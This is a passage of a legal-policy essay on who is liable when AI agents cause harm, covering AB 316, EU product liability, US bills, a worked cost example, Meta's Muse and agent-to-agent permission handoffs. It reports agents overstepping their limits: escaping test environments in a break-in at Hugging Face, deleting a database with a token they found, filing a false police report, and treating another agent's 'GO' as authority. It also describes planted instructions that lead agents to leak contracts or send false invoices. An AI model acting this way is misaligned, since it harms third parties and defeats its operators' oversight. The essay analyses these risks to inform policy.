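This is a reasonable way to separate a bad instruction from a bad product, but it could excuse an operator too easily. PocketOS never authorised the deletion, yet it had left the token where the agent could find it. A court would have to consider the access the operator left open as well as the instructions it gave.

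### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill added, such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The section still leaves the claimant to prove most of the case. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". In the leak, the firm that deployed the assistant could not say that it acted on its own, but could say that the developer had released a model it knew to be easy to deceive. The developer could reply that the firm should never have given a summariser permission to send, and AB 316 doesn't favour either argument.

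Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, thinks AB 316 assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer. One company's agent may now pass work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. No person chose that combination, and the operator may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence, but under its wording all three do, because each developed or used AI. A more serious problem is that each company's share of the fault is hard to work out without a record of what passed between the agents.

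Like Nugteren, Srinivasan would require logs and verifiable identities for agents. Srinivasan would also have legislators decide how to divide liability, for example by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. That presumption would give the victim a defendant to start with, and the developer could limit which outside agents the coordinating agent calls.

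### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes claims against manufacturers easier. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that the directive expressly treats software and AI as products, with strict liability for defects. A model built into an agent can count as a component, so an injured person may be able to claim against the agent builder, the model developer or both.

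Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent wiped their family photographs could have a claim, but PocketOS could not have claimed for its database. The client whose contract leaked would probably have no claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own.

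An operator that merely uses an agent is not its manufacturer, though it can become one by substantially modifying the product. Manufacturers face a common strict liability rule across the EU, but claims against operators mostly depend on each country's own law of fault. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases throughout the EU, but AIhub notes that it was withdrawn.

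### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over July's break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public. The complaint uses neither of the claims in the table.

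The unfair competition claim rests partly on Bonta's allegation that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The nuisance claim is about the danger to everyone whose computers are connected to the internet. Bonta rejects the description of the systems as "rogue". He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

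Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. These remedies would protect the public and punish the company, but Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Evidence that other companies had the same problem might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it would not show that they were adequate or rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled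 people.

Four days earlier, several non-profits had sued five developers together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The incidents it cites include one agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and another's access to paywalled vote-count data from Georgia. This suit also seeks court orders instead of compensation.

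Florida has taken a different approach in an earlier case about ChatGPT. The state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case may show whether a court will apply strict liability to a model developer, but it will not show how a court would treat an agent's permissions, because it concerns harm that allegedly followed conversations with a chatbot.

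### Whether courts will impose strict liability

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while nobody has settled what reasonable AI safety practice is. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

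If Calo is right, US law will continue to treat the parties unequally in practice. A claimant can establish what an operator should have done by comparing the agent's permissions with its task, but there is no equally simple test for a developer's training. Rossini argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026) that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for model developers. At least one reason to agree is that it is hard to prove what better training would have prevented.

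The gaps in the law matter more because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports this in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, along with experts' doubts that US law covers agents that go beyond their instructions. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also hopes that liability could restrain AI companies, but thinks the law needs three changes first.

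Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation against relying on liability alone, because the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. Ramakrishnan proposes that government bodies or independent experts check that developers investigate and reduce risks.

### Two bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It gained more sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, and PolicySoup lists it as still before the Judiciary Committee.

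The bill mainly targets developers, which it defines to include both agent builders and companies that train models. A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. Liability for the last would be strict. Harm would include financial and reputational injury, so the rental firms could claim for losses that other laws may not cover.

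An operator, which the bill calls a deployer, would be liable for its own conduct only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, it would be liable only in place of a developer that could not be sued or could not pay. Using the system as the developer intended counts as neither modification nor misuse. If the firm connected its email assistant to an administrator's account, that would be careless, but it probably wouldn't change the product's purpose or amount to intentional misuse. In that case, the bill would give the client no federal claim against the firm for the mistake that did most to widen the leak.

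The client might still sue under state law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. Even so, the federal claim would leave out much of what operators control. Developers would probably respond to it by specifying narrow intended uses, which would be more useful if it made clear which permissions an agent needs than if it only produced longer disclaimers.

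Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses permissions more directly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Act covers agents that consumers appoint to manage their accounts and transactions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a requirement that these agents keep records of what they do and act only with user authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable.

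The bill would bind the companies that provide such agents and large online platforms. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* explains that the June draft covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users in social media, e-commerce, personal finance or AI services. These platforms would have to give consumers' agents access on fair terms and offer rival agents an interface equivalent to the one their own agents use.

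The AI AGENT Act is one of the few proposals that would impose duties on tool providers. However, its stated purpose is to promote competition and make switching services easier, and its duties apply before harm, not after. A model developer would be covered only if it also offered a consumer agent or a large platform. A firm that uses an agent for its own office work would apparently fall outside the bill, and the draft's list of platform services does not include email. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

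### A worked example of liability rules

Liability also affects how much care companies take beforehand. In an invented example, a leak would cost a client $1,000. The developer can spend $20 on training and testing the model against planted instructions, and the operator can spend $20 on restricting and supervising the agent. The table gives the chance of a leak in each case and the total expected cost to everyone.

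| Who takes care | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Developer only | 4% | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| Operator only | 3% | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| Both | 0.5% | $5 | $40 | $45 |

It is best for both parties to take care. If the operator must pay for every leak, no matter who was careless, it takes care because that cuts its expected cost from $100 to $50. But the developer would gain nothing by spending $20 on care, so it doesn't, and the total cost stays at $50.

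The operator and the developer could both do better by bargaining. If the developer also took care, the operator's expected loss would fall from $30 to $5. The operator would gain by paying anything less than $25 for that care, and the developer would accept anything over $20. A bank might negotiate such a deal, but a small shop probably could not, and it would have no way to check that the developer had done the work. Better training also protects all of a developer's customers, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

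If only the developer is strictly liable, the developer takes care, the operator does not, and the total is $60. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* also proposes a single-party rule, making whoever runs a model answer for everything it does. With a downloaded model, that would often be the operator. The victim would not have to argue about fault, but in this example one party would still fail to take a useful precaution.

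Splitting every loss equally does not solve the problem. Once the operator takes care, the developer's care would reduce the expected loss by $25 but save the developer only $12.50. Once the developer takes care, the operator's care would reduce the loss by $35 but save the operator only $17.50. Neither saving covers the $20 cost of care, so one party remains careless and the total is $50 or $60.

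Now suppose each party answers for its own lack of care. If only one party is careless, it pays the whole loss. If both are careless, they split it, and a careful party pays nothing. When the operator is careful, a careless developer expects to pay $30, and when the developer is careful, a careless operator expects to pay $40, so each prefers to spend $20 on care. Each also prefers to spend $20 when the other is careless, because it would otherwise pay half of a $100 expected loss. Both therefore take care, and the total is $45.

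Under this rule, the client bears the remaining 0.5% risk. The law could make the operator pay for those leaks too without changing the result, because the operator's expected cost would be $25 if it were careful and still $40 if it were not. This would fit the argument for making the operator responsible by default for risks that no other duty covers.

The result depends on whether courts can recognise due care. If a careless developer escaped liability more than a third of the time, it would expect to pay less than $20 and would save money by doing nothing. A careless operator would save money only if it escaped more than half the time. The developer's care is also harder to judge, so courts are most likely to make mistakes where mistakes do the most damage. A duty set in advance could help by settling what care requires. Under the AI LEAD Act, for example, a court would treat a product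 that broke an applicable safety rule as defective with respect to the risk the rule addressed.

### How contracts move the cost

A court can order a business to pay the victim, but contracts often determine who bears the cost in the end. A developer's terms might cap a customer's recovery at a year's fees. If the shop paid $300 for its agent that year and owed a client $1,000, it could pass on at most $300 to the developer, even if the model was mostly to blame. The client did not agree to those terms, so the cap would not normally apply to a direct claim against the developer.

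An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party for a loss. A developer that indemnifies an operator against failures of the model again has a reason to prevent them. Indemnities can also run the other way. If the developer's terms required the operator to reimburse it for every claim, including claims caused by the developer's own carelessness, those terms would turn a rule based on each party's fault into strict liability on the operator. In the worked example, the developer would then stop taking care, and the total would rise from $45 back to $50.

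The AI LEAD Act would make some of these terms unenforceable. A developer could not use its contract with an operator to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from its product. The Act might not prevent an operator from indemnifying a developer, because an indemnity leaves the developer liable and changes only who ultimately pays. To make developers pay for their own carelessness, a legislature would have to expressly prohibit such indemnities, at least from small customers who cannot negotiate.

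### When a party cannot pay

A company with few assets has less to lose from liability. Suppose the operator in the example must pay for every leak but has only $200. Its expected payment is $20 if it takes no care. Taking care would cut that to $6 but cost $20, so it takes no care. The developer has no reason to act either, and the total rises to $100, the worst result in the table.

Liability based on each party's own fault would limit the damage. The operator would still be careless because it would expect to pay only $8 if the developer were careful. But the developer would still prefer to spend $20 on care, so the total cost would be $60. The client would recover at most $200 of a $1,000 loss from the operator, and nothing from a developer that had taken care.

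If the operator and the developer were both careless, the client might recover from the developer whatever the operator doesn't pay. In California, defendants who share the fault are each liable for all of the victim's economic loss, but only for their own share of losses such as pain and suffering. The client would therefore have reason to sue a developer worth billions, even if a court found it only slightly at fault. The AI LEAD Act would be less favorable to the client, because under it each party would be "jointly and severally liable" only for the portion of harm its own conduct caused.

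Under the bill, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the operator could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The operator could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but that right is worth little against a bankrupt company. If the court can reach the developer and the developer can pay, the court would have to dismiss the operator from the case unless the operator had modified or misused the product.

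This rule gives operators a reason to buy from suppliers that are solvent and easy to sue. It would also make a small shop answer for a foreign developer's training, which the shop could know almost nothing about. The bill has no matching rule that makes a developer pay for an insolvent operator's mistakes.

Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, could cover harm caused by an agent when the shop using it has no assets to pay damages. An insurer could charge less for an agent with a read-only token than for one with an administrator's account, which would give even that shop a reason to narrow the agent's access.

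## When the operator and developer are the same, or no operator can be found

Some model developers sell their own agents directly to the public. Some people download a model and run it without telling anyone, and some agents start other agents that no person chose. In debates about who should limit an agent's access, however, people usually assume that one company trained the model, another runs the agent, and a regulator can find both.

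### A model developer that sells its own agent

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine that also holds the user's data. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse uses Meta's own Muse Spark model, and that a separate agent, Sentinel, helps stop Muse from doing anything online that the user has not approved. Meta therefore develops the model, builds the agent and runs it from day to day.

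The user still makes some decisions. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) lists three: what Muse can read in a connected account, whether Meta can use the user's conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. Only the first and third affect what the agent can do.

Someone who connects a mailbox to Muse puts the agent to work and grants it a credential, which on a literal reading makes them the operator. But they decide only which account to connect and how much to accept of what Meta offers. Meta decides which scopes to request, how the screen explains them, which settings are on by default and which actions need approval. These are most of the decisions a business would answer for if it ran an agent for its staff.

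Existing law also treats private individuals differently from businesses. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, and UK data protection law exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the head of the UK's data protection regulator says Meta is responsible for Muse's compliance, as is any organisation that develops or deploys agents.

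Holding Meta responsible avoids the main objection to regulating model developers, that they do not know what a customer's agent is for. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents the agent as a way for people to meet their goals, a purpose so broad that hardly any permission is clearly excessive. But Muse receives each request directly. If someone asks for a train ticket, Meta's software could request access to their rail account for that task alone, and not to their email, without any employee reading the request.

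A company that is both developer and operator may also take better care. In the worked example of liability rules, the total cost was lowest when the developer and the operator both took precautions. A single company that had to pay for every leak would take both sets of precautions without any bargaining, because it would gain the whole benefit of each. It would have much less reason to do so if its terms left the user to bear the loss.

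The disadvantage of having one company as both operator and developer is that no other company checks its choices. A firm that buys an email assistant can ask the builder why it chose a particular model, and the builder can complain to the model's developer. A Muse user depends on Meta for the model, the permission screens and Sentinel, so one commercial decision could weaken all three. Scrutiny has to come from outside Meta. The company has agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, but it is voluntary.

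### What UK regulators expect of consumer agents

A week before Muse reached the UK, the four members of the DRCF wrote to the Chancellor, the Minister for AI and two other ministers about personal agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) draws on two published summaries of the letter to set out what the regulators expect of firms. Before launch, a firm must meet its legal obligations and check whether its service needs authorisation. It must also guard against fraud, misleading recommendations and uses of personal data that people would not expect. Its agent must leave users in control and must not undermine the resilience of the systems it connects to. The firm must assess any later change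 to the product against the same requirements.

KBY Technologies concludes that the letter moves liability to the deployer, but a letter to ministers cannot change who is liable, and KBY acknowledges that the regulators announced no new rule. The regulators' October statement also referred to organisations that deploy agents, which for a product like Muse points to Meta rather than the user.

The CMA (2026) was more specific when Muse launched in the UK on 24 November. It said suppliers must understand and act on the risks of their agents because they will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and what can go wrong. People must be able to control an agent's access and autonomy easily and understand the effect of each choice, and the terms must not surprise them about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA,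 though Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the regulator did not specify which clauses changed.

The CMA also urges customers to check their permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and to match them to the risks they are prepared to accept. This advice is not binding, but it is sensible for someone deciding whether to connect a bank account at all. It is less useful for single approvals, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Meta says Muse asks for approval before purchases and emails, but that does not show how carefully people read the requests.

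Consumer law requires Meta to explain a permission clearly and treat the customer fairly, but the CMA's statement does not require the permission to be as narrow as the task allows. A supplier could therefore describe broad access accurately and still request more than the task needs.

For Muse, a duty on operators works well if "operator" means Meta. If it means the customer, the duty works badly, because Meta could answer every complaint about excessive access by pointing to a consent screen that Meta itself designed. A duty on model developers would also fall on Meta, but its wording would have to cover the finished agent as well as the model. Dividing the duty between developer and operator adds little when Meta is both, though it would still give separate responsibilities to the retailers and banks whose services the agent uses.

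### When the agent handles money

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on the day Muse launched. The document is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that an agent may need authorisation once it stops giving information and starts to act, for example by moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. A company cannot avoid this by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities are regulated.

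*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may need authorisation: payment services, financial promotions, credit broking, financial advice and some information services. Because the list includes some information services, a company may need authorisation even if it has only read-only access to financial data.

Some agents will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later. For example, a personal agent might at first only explain household budgeting, and an update might then let it pay bills. Its purpose would still be to help someone manage a household, but its maker would now have to ask whether it was providing a payment service. The EU AI Act has no similar mechanism for an ordinary agent.

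The FCA expects regulated firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls those systems need, though authorisation does not itself impose least privilege. Firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm to consumers. If an agent asked to pay one electricity bill could empty the account, its maker would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator has since said agents need clear limits and has outlined good and poor practice.

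Banks have duties too, even when they had no part in building the agent. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability they would take on by doing so. This gives a tool provider a reason to build its own check, such as a spending limit that applies to the agent but not to its user.

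These rules make clear who is responsible, but only in finance. They don't cover a company whose agent sends a private photograph to the wrong person, because that isn't a payment service. Authorisation is also expensive for a small builder, so it may sell an agent that only gives information. That would limit the agent's permissions, but it would also leave more of the market to companies as large as Meta.

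### A downloaded model and an unknown operator

OpenClaw is free agent software that people run on their own computers or on rented servers, with a model of their choice. When someone runs it with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the agent can work without contacting the model developer.

Suppose a person connects such an agent to a mailbox and tells it to find customers for a small business. The agent reads a message containing planted instructions and sends false invoices to 5,000 strangers, who see only an email address. The person who started the agent is legally its operator, but may be untraceable, abroad or unable to pay. Compulsory insurance would not help if nobody knew who the operator was.

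Once people have their own copies of a model, its developer can do very little. It cannot close an operator's account or add a classifier, and releasing an improved version does not replace those copies. Some operators will also have retrained their copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

Any useful duty on the developer therefore has to apply before release. The developer could be required to measure how often the model obeys planted instructions, and how much it would cost someone to remove its safeguards by retraining it. It could also offer the model on its own servers for a few months first, to see how people misuse it while it can still withdraw access. The EU code's requirement to proceed only if the risks are acceptable matters more for these models than for hosted ones, because the developer cannot undo the release.

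The EU's AI Act requires model developers to inform people who build agents with their models, but it exempts developers of free and open-source models unless the models have systemic risk. The exemption makes models easier to share, but a person who assembles an agent at home may have no information about how easily an attacker could deceive the model.

The table applies the test of control to the parties other than the operator.

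| Party | Duty that could bind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model and its resistance to retraining before release, and publish the results | Cannot correct copies that people have downloaded |
| Makers of the agent software | Start with no access, ask before running commands, and keep passwords away from the model | Anyone can edit the code and remove the limits |
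| Hosting company | Keep a record of who rents each server, and disconnect one after a credible report of harm | Has no control over an agent on a home computer |
| Tool provider | Enforce scopes, cap unusual activity and suspend accounts | May not recognise harm that looks like normal use |

The makers of free software are the hardest of these to regulate. Safe defaults would protect the many people who never change them, but a volunteer who gives code away has no sales revenue to pay claims with, and might stop publishing if held liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells doesn't get this protection, and is better suited to bear a duty to set safe defaults.

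A hosting company usually knows who pays for a server but not what the server is doing. It would have to inspect customers' data to find out whether an agent had too much access, which would be a serious intrusion for a small gain. Requiring the company to respond to reports is more proportionate. This would not prevent the first false invoice, but it could end a campaign that the operator was unable or unwilling to stop.

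The mail service can cap outgoing messages without identifying anyone. At 100 messages an hour, the agent would need 50 hours to send all 5,000 invoices, and complaints would probably arrive well before then. The cap works whichever model the agent uses, even if the operator is the attacker.

Tool providers can go further and refuse agents altogether. KBY Technologies cites a report in The Register that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart admits them through its own gateway and United Airlines bans transactions by unauthorised bots. In the UK, Meta has partnerships with retailers and travel companies including Sainsbury's, Argos, easyJet and Trainline, according to Radar Digital. If services admit only agents whose makers have signed an agreement, few may accept a careful agent that someone runs at home. This would hurt competition, and an agent disguised as an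 ordinary browser might still get in.

Public services face the same decision. Loosemore criticises the UK government for not publishing a position on agents that use its services on behalf of citizens, and argues that the rules should not simply follow those for commerce. A wrongly submitted benefit claim can be harder to correct than a wrongly ordered pair of shoes.

When someone runs their own agent, the operator is still the right person to hold responsible, and that may be enough if a victim can find them and the loss is small. But nobody can enforce that responsibility against an unknown operator. Strict liability for the developer would give victims someone to sue, but the developer would then pay for harm done by modified copies used in ways it never saw, and many developers would stop releasing weights. Firms that run open-weight models to keep their data on their own machines would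 lose that option. Dividing the duty gives the most protection, although much of the work falls on mail services, banks and shops that never agreed to deal with the agent.

### Access passed from agent to agent

In their March 2026 paper, the DRCF's members described agents as systems that can interact with other agents as well as people. Suppose a user gives a personal agent access to a calendar, a mailbox and a payment card, and asks it to arrange a trip. The agent starts a second agent, built by another company, to book the flights. The user has never heard of the flight agent, but it can now spend money.

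Who granted that permission depends on how the flight agent got its access. The personal agent may have handed over a copy of its own token. The service then cannot distinguish between the two agents, and if the token also covers the mailbox, the flight agent can read the mail. Requesting a new, narrower token is safer. OAuth's token exchange extension supports this, and the new token can identify both the user and the agent acting for them. The flight agent may instead already have a credential from its own operator and receive only instructions from the personal agent.

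If the flight agent uses its own credential, its operator granted the permission. If it uses a token that the personal agent passed on, the permission came originally from the user, because the personal agent had no authority of its own. But the user may never have agreed to let the personal agent share that access. A builder whose software copies the full token to every new agent, with no setting to prevent it, has made that decision for the user and should answer for it.

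A rule that no agent may pass on more permissions than it holds would stop access from growing with each handoff. The personal agent could give the flight agent only permissions that the user had granted it, and the flight agent could give a third agent only permissions that it had received from the personal agent. A service can check each handoff without knowing about the others.

The rule would allow the personal agent to pass on all its access, so least privilege has to apply at each handoff too. The rule also covers only the access that agents pass on, so it doesn't apply to the email assistant and the scheduling agent that together leaked a contract. Each had its own permissions, and neither passed any to the other.

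Asking the user to approve every handoff would soon become impractical. If an agent starts three others, each of those starts three more, and so on for four rounds, the user would have to give 120 approvals. The limits have to be in place before the first agent starts work.

Srinivasan proposes that every handoff leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. That record would help a court trace an error, but it would not show who had allowed the flight agent to use the card. The last three rows of the table add the information an inspector would need to find that out.

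| Entry in the record | Example | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and its developer | Flight agent, built by company B | Who made the agent that acted |
| Instructions received | Book a return flight to Lisbon | Whether the agent departed from its task |
| Output | One booking, £240 | What the agent did |
| Permissions passed on | Pay one airline, up to £300 | Whether the access fitted the task |
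| Source of the authority | User's approval on 3 December | Which person or company granted the access |
| Expiry and onward use | Ends after one payment; no further handoff | Whether a later agent could lawfully have it |

For the fifth row, the record would need a link to an approval by a person or company, signed so that an agent could not forge it. An agent's own claim to have authority is not enough. During the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's agents treated another agent's "GO" as permission.

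Parts of such a system exist. Srinivasan points to work on agent identity by NIST, the US standards agency, and to common formats for logging agents' actions from the OpenTelemetry project. Without verifiable identities, no one could trace a harmful action to the company responsible, even with a perfect log. No law yet requires companies to use these tools together. The logs would also contain private instructions and payment details, so the companies that kept them would take on another security risk.

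Product liability law fits these arrangements badly. US courts have rules for products assembled from several makers' parts, but Srinivasan notes that these rules assume someone chose the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the personal agent's developer had "assembled" a product from agents that its software selected only at runtime.

A duty on model developers is hard to apply to the flight booking, because each agent may use a different model and the excessive access may have nothing to do with any of the models. A divided duty fits better because the builder controls what its agent passes on by default, the operator sets the original limits, and the service checks the token. But a divided duty depends on a record of where the access came from, because without one each company can say it came from somebody else.

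If no record exists, the operator of the first agent should answer for the access its agent passed on. This is harsh on a business whose supplier chose the other agents, but it gives the business a reason to refuse software that keeps no records. When the first agent is a consumer product such as Muse, the company that offers it should be treated as the operator, since the user could not see or prevent the handoff.
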